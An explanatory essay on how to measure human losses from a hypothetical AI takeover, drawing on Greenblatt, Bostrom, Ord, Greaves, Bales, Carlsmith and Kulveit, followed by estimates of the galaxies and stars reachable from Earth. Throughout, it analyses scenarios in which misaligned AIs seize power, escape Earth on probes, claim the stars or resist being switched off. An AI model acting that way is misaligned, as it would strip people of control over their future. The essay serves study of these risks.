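# The extent of earth-originating civilisation's power and the size of losses from AI takeover

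## What does "all the power of earth-originating civilisation" mean, and why does it matter?

In a hypothetical AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems take power from humans and keep it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how likely this is and how many people would die. How much humanity would lose also depends on what "power" covers. It could mean control of today's governments, armies and companies, control of the whole planet, or control of everything that people or machines they built might one day reach from Earth, which includes a great many galaxies. The phrase "all the power of earth-originating civilisation" suggests the widest reading, because a civilisation that began on Earth can leave it.

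### Greenblatt's definition

The wording comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The notes, which he describes as low-effort and on a very speculative topic, discuss what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over. By takeover he means that such AIs end up "seizing effectively all power", which he specifies in a footnote as "all power of earth-originating civilizations". In the singular, earth-originating civilisation means every agent and institution that descends from life on Earth, including AIs built here, whoever is in charge.

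A misaligned AI, in Greenblatt's sense, goes egregiously against its developer's intentions, and no other human group controls it. A general who overthrows a government with the help of an obedient AI has carried out a human coup. If thieves steal an AI and use it against its developer, humans still direct it, so this is not a takeover by misaligned AI either.

Greenblatt also leaves out power that AIs buy. If AIs grew rich by selling their services, bought most of the world's assets from willing humans, and largely kept their bargains, they might hold nearly everything without having taken over. He also excludes any outcome in which digital post-humans, such as emulated minds (computer copies of human brains), hold an appreciable share of the power, though who counts as human here is open to dispute.

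The word "effectively" means that humans could keep a city or an island after a takeover, as long as what they keep is negligible compared with the total. Judging what is negligible requires knowing the total, which Greenblatt defines in the footnote. He doesn't name a region of space there, but elsewhere in the notes he expresses the resources needed for humans to survive as a fraction of all the resources the AIs could ultimately reach. This fits a cosmic reading much better than a planetary one.

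"Earth-originating" avoids problems with both "human" and "on Earth". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers these alternatives while looking for a definition of extinction. She finds "the end of the human species" too narrow, because it would be no cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved into a new species. She also rejects a definition based on "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". If the Earth became uninhabitable while people lived equally good lives on other planets, there would be no catastrophe of the relevant kind, since physical location has no moral importance in itself. But an unrelated alien civilisation elsewhere would not make up for the end of life from Earth. "Earth-originating" handles both cases because it covers whatever descends from life on Earth, wherever it lives.

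### Extinction and survival after a takeover

Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He defines death more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count those people as dead, since they would have become extremely different people without their informed consent. He counts uploading (scanning a person's brain and running the scan on a computer) as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and as survival otherwise. He does not count it as extinction if humans make an informed choice to die out or to change themselves into something very unlike humans.

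In any outcome short of extinction, called partial survival, some or all humans live on but control only a small share of the resources. If they can never regain a significant share, they are permanently disempowered. Greenblatt thinks extinction is less likely than not after a takeover, which makes partial survival the more likely result. He adds that the future would probably still be much less good, because the cosmic endowment would be put to much worse use.

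The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that earth-originating civilisation could eventually use. It is very large but limited. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, noted that the universe appears to be infinite, but that the part humans could colonise is finite, as far as we know.

### A case in which humans keep the Earth

In one hypothetical takeover, misaligned AIs leave the Earth to the people living on it. Nobody dies, and people keep their homes, farms and parliaments. Meanwhile the AIs send probes to the other planets and then to other stars, and eventually use nearly everything within reach for purposes that no human chose. People on Earth can see some of this through telescopes, but they can never follow the AIs into space.

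Two people could agree on every event in the story and still disagree about how much humans have lost, because they count different things. Humans have lost nothing if only the Earth counts, since they still hold it, but they have lost almost everything if the total includes every star that a civilisation from Earth could reach, because the Earth is a tiny part of that total.

They would even disagree about whether a takeover happened. The story plainly meets Greenblatt's condition if power includes power over the stars, but not if it means only power over the Earth, because the AIs have seized none of that.

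The case is optimistic about how humans would fare. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter, or might keep them only as uploads. It also seems odd to say that humans "hold" a planet that far stronger AIs could take from them at any moment. But the case is useful because it sets aside death and suffering, so we can consider what else would be lost.

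### Existential catastrophe

In the literature on existential risk, a catastrophe can consist of losing potential, meaning what could have been. On this view, humans can lose other galaxies even though they do not own them today.

Bostrom gave the first definition of an existential risk in 2002. It covers events that would wipe out all intelligent life from Earth, and events that would "permanently and drastically" reduce what such life could achieve. Greaves quotes his 2013 version, which is probably the most cited. Its two possibilities are "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is needed because all life must end some day, and a civilisation that lasted as long as physics allows would have suffered no catastrophe. Greaves notes that Bostrom strictly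 defines only existential risk and leaves the reader to infer what an existential catastrophe is.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He describes the scale of that potential at the start of the book. He expects the Earth to remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and thinks that people who learned to travel further could have trillions of years and billions of worlds to explore. Greaves regards Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction because extinction obviously destroys the potential, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something broader than the species.

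Both writers therefore count some futures with living humans in them as existential catastrophes. Ord sorts the catastrophes into extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation is permanently lost; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". The destruction need not be complete, since he includes cases where some very minor kinds of flourishing remain possible, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes this passage from his book.

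The same post quotes a remark by Ord that is closely relevant to the people who keep the Earth. He writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then an event that merely locked in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may already have committed them to a very poor life.

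Bostrom's list of scenarios shows how AI can lead to either kind of loss. He puts a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) under "bangs", his name for sudden extinction. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. He lists a flawed superintelligence again under "shrieks", in which an advanced successor to present humanity arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. Humans confined to a well-kept Earth would perhaps fit best under "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop beyond the present human condition. Bostrom had other causes of crunches in mind, chiefly resource depletion and stagnant world governments, and he thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

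AI takeover differs from existential catastrophe. Takeover, as Greenblatt defines it, is about who holds power, while existential catastrophe is about how much of a good future is lost. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, another Convergence Analysis post, reports that Ord asks readers to include under "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. If the AIs that took over were moral agents in this sense and used the stars well, much of the potential might survive even though humans had lost control of it. Greaves accepts that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings are intelligent and sentient. She allows that even replacement by AIs without feelings might not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. Ord, by contrast, describes a world in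 which people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, not realising how much less valuable the machines are.

"Potential" is also hard to define. One definition Ord considers is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects with the case of a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so by this definition hardly any potential has been lost, yet the dictatorship's arrival is surely a catastrophe. Her objection also applies to an AI takeover that humans survive. The AIs might give the stars back to humanity after a million years, but that faint chance shouldn't make the takeover count as harmless.

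Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Setting aside some refinements about how to compute E(C), the event is an existential catastrophe when

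E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and it acts as the measuring rod. Applied to a takeover that leaves survivors, the test is whether the loss comes close to the loss from extinction or falls well short of it.

As she acknowledges, the rod is useful only if early extinction is enormously bad. That follows naturally if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to the particular people it is bad for.

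### Scope, share and value

A dispute about what humans lose when they keep only the Earth can turn on any of three questions.

One question is whether to count the resources of the Earth, the solar system or the whole cosmic endowment. The total is limited because some galaxies are too far away for anything from Earth ever to reach, and other civilisations may already have claims on part of the rest. Within those limits, the choice depends on the purpose of the count. Distant galaxies matter little to a government planning for the next thirty years, but a philosopher asking how much good the future could hold would need to include them.

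The human share, s, is the fraction of the resources in scope that humans, or successors they endorse, control in the long run. Extinction means that s is zero. The share depends on the scope, so humans who keep only the Earth have all of the resources if the scope is the Earth, but almost none if it is the reachable universe. A small share can still be a large amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observed that a single galaxy, even if it were only a billionth of the reachable total, would still contain a hundred billion stars. The commenter was arguing that an AI might not give up so much for the sake of humans, but the amount would be just as large for humans who received it.

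The size of the loss also depends on how value scales with the share of resources humans keep. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, are always worth twice as much. Humans left with one planet would then have lost nearly everything of value, and their fate would be only slightly better than extinction. Others think that each further unit of resources adds less value, or that total value has a ceiling. On these views, a single flourishing planet might achieve a good part of all the value possible, which would make it far better than extinction. In either case, the loss also depends on what the AIs do with the remaining resources, which could be good, worthless or terrible.

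Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews, whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That is easy to accept for someone who values the whole cosmic endowment linearly, since most of the loss comes from the takeover itself, whether or not people survive. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or who thinks one good planet is worth a great deal, has much more reason to want a more precise estimate.

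## What counts as power, and who belongs to earth-originating civilisation?

### Power over people and power to do things

Greenblatt of Redwood Research does not define "power" itself. Philosophers use the word in at least two senses, which Bales (2024) distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. A person has power to do things if they can take a wide range of actions. For example, a hermit with an axe and a forest has power to do many things but no power over anybody.

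Power over people doesn't always harm them. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses the position to help them. Bales therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others. He uses "incapacitation" for cases where AIs take away people's ability to find food and shelter, form friendships and build good lives. He uses "disenfranchisement" for cases where humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation as a whole, even if only a dictator had that influence before.

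Bales argues that inferring that humans must lose power if AIs gain it confuses the two senses. Domination requires someone to dominate, so it always comes at another's expense, but gaining the power to do things need not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, but the patients may be able to do more too. The standard argument that AIs will seek power is about the power to do things. Money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all have a reason to want them. Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't show that humans would lose anything.

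AIs might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching the AIs off. But this requires AIs that are strong enough to overpower humans and still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. The argument is also much simpler if force works better than trade. Alternatively, AIs might take the land, energy and materials that people need without trying to control anyone. This is most likely if their goals have no natural limit. A program whose goal is to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, whereas one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might use any resource it could get. Bales considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

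People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If faulty AIs wrecked the food supply, people would have lost control of something they care about, even though no AI would be ruling them.

Shares of a fixed total are different, because any share AIs hold is one that humans don't. People's share can therefore shrink to almost nothing while their power to do things grows. Bales describes a case much like the one in which humans keep the Earth. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-sized civilisation. The people could live well, perhaps better than anyone does now. He counts them as disenfranchised, because they have no say in "the broadest sweep of civilisation".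 But he leaves open whether they are disempowered, since they can still create a flourishing society of their own. He finds it hard to decide whether the word applies without also judging how bad the outcome is. It seems better to describe what the people hold and to argue separately about how bad that is.

### Power held today and resources nobody holds yet

Some of the power at stake in a takeover already exists. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists things a misaligned AI could use to gain power, including computers, money, automated factories, human labour, political influence and weapons. Humans own or command nearly all of these today. But nobody owns the Andromeda galaxy, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to seize it. The most anyone could do from here is control the means of reaching it and stop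 others from going. An AI that did this would in effect have decided who gets Andromeda, millions of years before anyone arrived.

The same group would usually hold both kinds of power, because whoever controls the factories and launch sites controls who leaves Earth. But different groups could hold them. A few AIs could escape on a single spacecraft and spread from star to star faster than humans can follow. Humans would still control every army, bank and parliament on Earth, but the AIs would get nearly all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever control. AIs could also rule the Earth for fifty years, until people overthrew them and went on to settle the galaxies themselves. Those AIs would have held all the power that existed during their rule, but that would be a tiny share of the total over all time.

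Taking an unowned star also differs from robbing someone. Bales notes that acquiring a resource need not deprive anyone, as when a new mining technology increases the supply, but that it can deprive others even without theft if the easily available stock is limited. The number of reachable stars is limited, so an AI that takes one leaves fewer for everyone else even if nobody currently owns it.

If the total includes everything that agents from Earth will ever control, then a takeover has to be permanent, or very nearly so. Greenblatt doesn't use the word "permanent" in his definition, but AIs that gave up control next century would not have seized effectively all of that total. Other writers have to add permanence as a separate condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but lose any meaningful influence over the direction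 of civilisation. It counts them as permanently disempowered only if they also will never have a realistic way to regain that influence.

### AIs built on Earth

An AI built on Earth belongs to earth-originating civilisation, even if it is misaligned. It has no biological ancestors, but neither does a parliament or a bank, and people made all three. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human because they consist largely of humans, though he adds that this doesn't make them innocuous. A misaligned AI isn't human even in that extended sense.

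An AI takeover therefore transfers the civilisation's power to new holders, and need not reduce it at all. An asteroid that killed every intelligent being on Earth, and smashed the machines as well, would destroy that power instead. Nobody from Earth would inherit anything, and the stars would go unused unless aliens reached them. An astronomer in another galaxy who saw signs of industry spreading through the Milky Way might be unable to tell whether humans or AIs were responsible. After the asteroid, there would be nothing to see. (If some animals survived, and their descendants became intelligent many millions of years later, their civilisation would be earth-originating too, so part of the loss would only be a delay.)

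Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" may or may not include AI. An AI that can take over the world is surely intelligent, and it comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, then a takeover that killed every human would not annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the AIs permanently and drastically curtailed that life's potential. If machines are not life, the same takeover is annihilation, and so an existential catastrophe whatever happens to potential. In 2002 Bostrom listed an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device among the sudden extinctions, even though the AI survives, which suggests that he wasn't counting such a machine as life.

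His later versions depend heavily on the word "desirable". AIs might develop on a vast scale without any of that development being desirable, for example by covering galaxies with computers that calculate the digits of pi. Whether it is desirable depends partly on whether the AIs' own lives have value. Greenblatt's wording avoids the question of whether AIs are alive, since a civilisation can have non-living members, but it leaves open how good the future will be. Carlsmith likewise uses separate premises for the claim that misaligned AIs will disempower humanity and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe.

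### How much is "effectively all"?

Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment resembles Greenblatt's definition of takeover, but it concerns the share of people who lose power rather than the share of power that AIs hold. Greenblatt requires AIs to hold effectively all the power, whereas Carlsmith imagines AIs whose power-seeking ends in "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" ("~" means "roughly").

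Suppose a thousand people keep half the galaxies, AIs take the other half, and the remaining billions of people have nothing. Roughly all of humanity is powerless, but the AIs don't have effectively all the power. Now suppose every person keeps a house, a garden and a vote on how to run the Earth, while AIs control everything beyond the Moon. The AIs have effectively all the power if the total includes power beyond Earth. Whether the people are disempowered depends on the comparison. Carlsmith describes humans as disempowered relative to the systems they created, and compares their position to that of chimpanzees today, who have lost out to humans even though no single human rules the world. By that standard, the people with gardens are disempowered whether one AI controls everything beyond the Moon or thousands of rival AIs divide it.

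A numerical threshold would make "effectively all" more precise. For example, a takeover could require misaligned AIs to hold at least 99% of the resources. A war would then end in takeover if a treaty left humans with 0.1% of galaxies, but not if it left them with 5%. Carlsmith briefly considers compromises in which humans share power with misaligned AIs because they cannot get rid of them or will not accept what that would take. He doubts that these would be stable, since AIs with long-term goals would have a reason to keep gaining power and would continue to have chances to do so. The threshold should therefore apply to what each side holds in the long run rather than when they sign a treaty.

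But no sensible threshold would settle the case of the people who keep only the Earth, because that depends on the scope. A threshold also exaggerates small differences. Humans who end up with 1.1% of the galaxies have lost about as much as humans who end up with 0.9%, but only the second outcome would count as a takeover.

"Effectively all" is also a strong claim about what AIs would want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that AIs would disempower humanity requires showing that they would pursue power to that degree. He examines an informal argument from misalignment and a well-known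 mathematical result about power-seeking, and concludes that neither shows this.

According to Thorstad, one kind of AI that would disempower humans is one that values some goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh whatever it sees as bad about doing so. A wider scope makes this easier to imagine, since an AI could achieve far more with a billion galaxies than with one planet. But most of those galaxies are far from any humans. An AI that wanted them might have to stop people from competing for them, but it would not need to take people's homes.

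### Four borderline cases

Greenblatt's definition also depends on how the AIs get their power, and on who counts as human. The easiest way to test his exclusions is to compare cases where humans end up with the same share in different ways.

Suppose that AIs offer humanity cures for every disease in return for the right to settle nearly all the reachable galaxies. Humans agree and keep one galaxy in a million for themselves, and the AIs honour the deal for ever. This isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, because the AIs gave something in exchange for the galaxies. If they had seized the same galaxies by force, it would have been a takeover, even though humans would have kept the same share.

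The sale is surely better for humans, who chose it and got something in return. The share doesn't reflect this, because humans received medicine rather than galaxies. It is also doubtful how voluntary the sale would be. Nobody owns the galaxies, so it isn't clear who has the right to sell them, and people not yet born would have no say. Bales mentions critics who think that powerful countries use trade and lending to gain power over weaker ones, and AIs could perhaps do the same to humans. Carlsmith would draw the line differently from Greenblatt. He allows that misaligned AIs might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services, and his premise could still be true if humans ended up permanently disempowered without intending it.

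Suppose a small group of people commands obedient AIs, which control every reachable galaxy on the group's behalf. As with the general's coup, this is not a takeover by misaligned AI, and the human share is 100%. Yet almost everyone outside the group might have nothing. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so some people can be in control of a situation in which others have lost it. The human share would also be 100% if everyone governed the galaxies together, so a high share doesn't guarantee that most people do well.

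Suppose uploaded people hold 10% of the galaxies and misaligned AIs hold the rest. Greenblatt excludes this case. AIs with 90% don't have effectively all the power anyway, but uploaded people run on computers, so without the exclusion someone might count them among the AIs, which would make the human share zero instead of 10%. Greenblatt's account of death suggests a test. If the uploads count as survivors, it would be strange not to count what they own. If they are copies that an AI made against people's will and rewired to approve of it, they are closer to being the AI's property. The number of copies doesn't affect the share, since someone who runs a billion copies of herself on one planet still has only that planet.

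Humans might also cede control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. In the United States, payments for labour equal around 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals around 70%. If AIs do the work instead, people lose their wages, and with them their main influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose out to companies that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have little incentive to represent their citizens. People could try to use the state to protect their position, but the companies that gain from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state as well.

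In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans stay rich and live on shares or a basic income, but almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, AIs outcompete humans for land and energy, and people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy looks wealthy.

Neither version fits Greenblatt's definition well, because nobody seizes anything and each AI might be doing exactly what its developer intended. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the process. But if the process continued into space, humans might end up with one galaxy in a million, the same as after a violent takeover.

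Humans' share of power can be hard to determine while power is shifting to AIs. People might still legally own the AI companies long after losing the ability to direct them, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AIs may effectively own themselves. It seems best to go by practical control rather than legal ownership. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a similar standard for human agency: whether people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AIs. If shareholders could still vote to change what the AIs do with a galaxy, and the AIs would obey, then humans control that galaxy, even if the shareholders rarely vote.

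Consent also matters, because the human share includes whatever is held by successors that humans endorse. During a gradual loss of control, people may agree to every step without agreeing to the result. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs may ultimately be the right path for humanity, but he wants humanity to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what it is doing. If people chose AI successors in that way, the share could be close to 100% even with no biological humans left, whereas it would be close to zero if they drifted into the same arrangement without endorsing it.

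### The total and the human share

We can compare losses across all these cases using two quantities that don't depend on how anyone gained power. Let R be all the resources that agents from Earth will ever control, whoever those agents are, and let s be the human share of R. Humans then end up with s × R. R cannot exceed the cosmic endowment, whose size depends on how fast things from Earth can travel and how fast the universe expands.

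If misaligned AIs hold a share *a* of the resources, *s* is at most 1 − *a*. A takeover that gives them 99% or more therefore leaves humans with 1% or less. But *s* can also be that small without a takeover, as it is after the sale of the galaxies or a gradual loss of control.

The takeover and the asteroid both leave humans with a tiny amount, s × R, but for different reasons. After a takeover, R may be as large as ever while the human share, s, falls almost to zero. After the asteroid, R falls almost to zero, so s hardly matters.

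A takeover could also change R, and then s alone gives a misleading picture of the loss. Suppose humans, left to themselves, would have settled ten galaxies and left the rest alone. Instead, AIs take over and settle nearly a million, leaving one to humans. The human share has dropped from everything to about a millionth. But humans have one galaxy where they would have had ten, so they have lost 90% of the resources they would have used. In general, the fraction they lose is

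1 − (s × R) / (s₀ × R₀),

where s₀ and R₀ are the share and the total as they would have been without the takeover. If humans would have held everything, and the takeover leaves the total unchanged, this is simply 1 − s.

Some people will think 90% is too low, because humans have also lost the chance to change their minds and settle the other galaxies. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which concerns potential, lends some support to this view. On that view, the whole cosmic endowment should replace s₀ × R₀, and the loss is again very close to 100%.

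## How much of the universe could a civilisation from Earth reach?

The accelerating expansion of the universe puts an upper limit on R, the resources that agents from Earth will ever control. Some galaxies are already so far away that nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach them, even at the speed of light. The size of the reachable region depends on how fast spacecraft can travel, when they leave, and whether the acceleration continues.

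### Why accelerating expansion sets a limit

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the furthest are moving fastest. Cosmologists explain this by saying that the space between galaxies is expanding. They measure the expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of any large region of space at time t divided by its size today. When the scale factor reaches 2, galaxies now 10 billion light years apart will be 20 billion light years apart. Planets and galaxies don't grow, because gravity and other forces hold them together. Gravity also keeps the Milky Way close to the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group.

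Comoving distance is distance divided by the scale factor. It equals the actual distance today, and for any galaxy it stays nearly constant as the universe expands. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away will keep a comoving distance of about 10 billion light years, however far it recedes.

Light always travels one light year per year, but once space has doubled in scale, a light year of real distance is only half a light year on the map. In a short time dt, light therefore covers a comoving distance of c dt / a(t), where c is the speed of light. The total for light that leaves today and travels for ever is

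r = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

If the scale factor grew slowly, this sum would increase without limit, and light would eventually reach every galaxy. But if the scale factor grows fast enough, the amount added each year shrinks so quickly that the sum stays finite.

In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Dark energy is an unknown form of energy that fills space and, in this model, doesn't thin out as space grows. In the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years. If distances were already doubling at that rate, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never exceed it. The true limit is slightly lower because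 matter still contributes to the expansion rate, so space is growing proportionally faster now than it will later.

Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. They usually define it from the observer's side, as the boundary between events happening now that we will eventually be able to see and those we never will (Davis 2026, *The Expanding Universe*). The distance is the same in both directions, since light takes as long to travel from a galaxy to us as from us to that galaxy.

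### Galaxies and stars within reach

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the radius of the reachable region at 16.5 billion light years and proposes the name "affectable universe" for everything inside it. Light released at the Big Bang could cover at most 62.9 billion light years of comoving distance over all time. It has covered 46.4 billion in the 13.8 billion years so far, and the radius is the remaining 16.5 billion.

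The distance that light has already covered is also the radius of the observable universe, since light from anything further away has not had time to reach us. We can see much further than we can travel. The reachable region has (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the observable universe's volume, so more than 95% of observable galaxies are already out of reach. Davis notes that most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have crossed the event horizon, and that we will never see them as they are today.

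Ord estimates the number of galaxies from a survey-based density of about 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. This gives around 17.5 billion galaxies in the reachable region, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, compared with about 400 billion in the observable universe. The true number could be higher if astronomers have missed many small, faint galaxies, but the average galaxy would then be smaller and fainter.

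We could reach some galaxies that recede from us faster than light. Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away recede that fast, and the region we could reach extends to 16.5 billion light years. A light signal sent to a galaxy between those distances can eventually catch up with it, because the expansion of the space behind the signal carries the signal away from us too.

The number of stars is a better measure of resources than the number of galaxies, because galaxies vary so much in size. Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, gives a separate estimate of about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, using older measurements of the universe's expansion. It puts the outer limit at 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, and the density at five billion stars per cubic megaparsec. The density estimate is based on the average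 spacing of bright galaxies and the Milky Way's ratio of stars to light, then roughly doubled because some other types of galaxy have more stars for the same amount of light.

With Ord's slightly larger radius, the same density would give 2.7 × 10²¹ stars. The two estimates therefore agree if the true number is near the bottom of Ord's range. A reasonable round figure is 2 × 10²¹, or about a hundred billion stars per galaxy.

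### Slower travel

No spacecraft can travel quite as fast as light. If one could keep up a constant fraction f of light speed, measured against the galaxies it was passing, it would cover f times as much of the map as light does in every period of its journey. Its maximum range would therefore be f times the range of light. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the number of galaxies it could reach is

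N ≈ 20 billion × f³.

At half the speed of light, a civilisation could reach an eighth as many galaxies as at light speed, or 2.5 billion. At a tenth, it could reach only a thousandth as many, or 20 million. The formula becomes unreliable below about 2% of light speed, because the number of galaxies within reach on shorter journeys depends on how galaxies are arranged near ours. Below about 0.2%, a spacecraft from Earth couldn't escape the Milky Way.

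A coasting craft slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, because its momentum falls by the same factor as space expands. By the time space has doubled in scale, a craft that set off at 50% of light speed will be travelling at only 28%. One that set off at 99% will still be travelling at 96%, because near light speed even a large loss of momentum reduces speed only slightly. A craft can regain its original speed by stopping at a galaxy, refuelling and setting off again.

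Ord's numbers are higher than those of Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) mostly because their paper, *Eternity in six hours*, assumes probes that accelerate once and then coast all the way. The table compares coasting with travelling at constant speed. The galaxy counts for constant speed come from the formula above.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Range at constant speed (billion light years) | Galaxies at constant speed (billions) | Range when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies when coasting (billions) |
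|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 13.2 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 16.3 | 19 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

At half the speed of light, coasting cuts the range nearly in half and the volume by a factor of about seven. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, and put their number in the observable universe at 170 billion, compared with Ord's 400 billion. The rest of the difference between the estimates comes from older measurements of the universe's expansion and Ord's rounding.

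A few stops would recover most of the range lost by coasting. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that at half the speed of light, one stop every billion years would extend the range from 1.24 to 2.31 billion parsecs, while continuous acceleration would only raise it to 2.36 billion. The constant-speed counts therefore seem best for a civilisation patient enough to make stops, and the coasting counts for one that launches everything at once from home.

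Most of these journeys would end while stars are still shining. At any constant fraction of light speed, travellers would reach half of the galaxies within their range in 30 billion years and 99% of them in 100 billion. Even at light speed, a traveller could return to Earth only from within about 8.2 billion light years, which is half the maximum radius and contains an eighth of the volume. Settlers beyond that distance could never send a message back to Earth. No government could therefore supervise the whole region, and whoever launched the probes would have to decide beforehand what the distant ones should do.

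### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could launch missions to billions of galaxies with the resources of a single solar system, because it would only need to send one small machine to each galaxy. Each machine would land on an asteroid or planet, copy itself using local materials, and build whatever it needed to send further copies to the galaxy's other stars.

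"Eternity in Six Hours" calls the part of a probe that has to arrive the replicator. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree that produces more acorns, and the paper assumes that future engineers could build something comparable weighing 30 grams, including an AI to run it. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a detailed design from 1980.

The energy would come from the Sun. Automated machines would start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into more solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Each new collector would speed up the mining, so the available power would grow exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four, and that the collectors would then convert a third of the Sun's output into usable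 power.

Electromagnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes, which would need to carry fuel only to slow down at the other end. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes of 35 tonnes with nuclear fission rockets at 50% of light speed, 15 tonnes with fusion rockets at 80%, and 5 kilograms with antimatter rockets at 99%. They allow two probes per galaxy at the two slower speeds and forty at 99%, because at that speed a collision with a tiny grain of dust could destroy a probe.

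Fusion rockets would need the most energy, about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The collectors would gather enough in six hours, assuming the launch system wastes half of what they collect. Antimatter rockets would take a little over two hours and fission rockets half an hour. With 500-tonne replicators, the collection time rises to between about 900 and 11,000 years, depending on the rocket, which is still short compared with a journey of billions of years.

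The weakest part of the design is the rocket that slows the probe down. The fuel it needs depends very strongly on how fast the exhaust leaves the engine. If the exhaust speed is u, the mass at launch divided by the mass that arrives is

exp[ artanh(v/c) / (u/c) ],

where v is the speed that the probe has to lose. Armstrong and Sandberg assume fission exhaust at about 4% of light speed. The ratio for a probe travelling at half the speed of light is then about a million, so 30 grams at arrival requires 31 tonnes at launch.

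Chemical rockets today expel exhaust at only about a thousandth of one per cent of light speed. A fission rocket could reach 4% only if nearly all the energy released by splitting atoms went into the exhaust, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume 90% does. A rocket that let the fragments of split atoms fly straight out of the engine might come close, but nobody has built one. Halving the exhaust speed would square the mass ratio, raising it to about a trillion, and each probe would then weigh over 30 million tonnes with its fuel.

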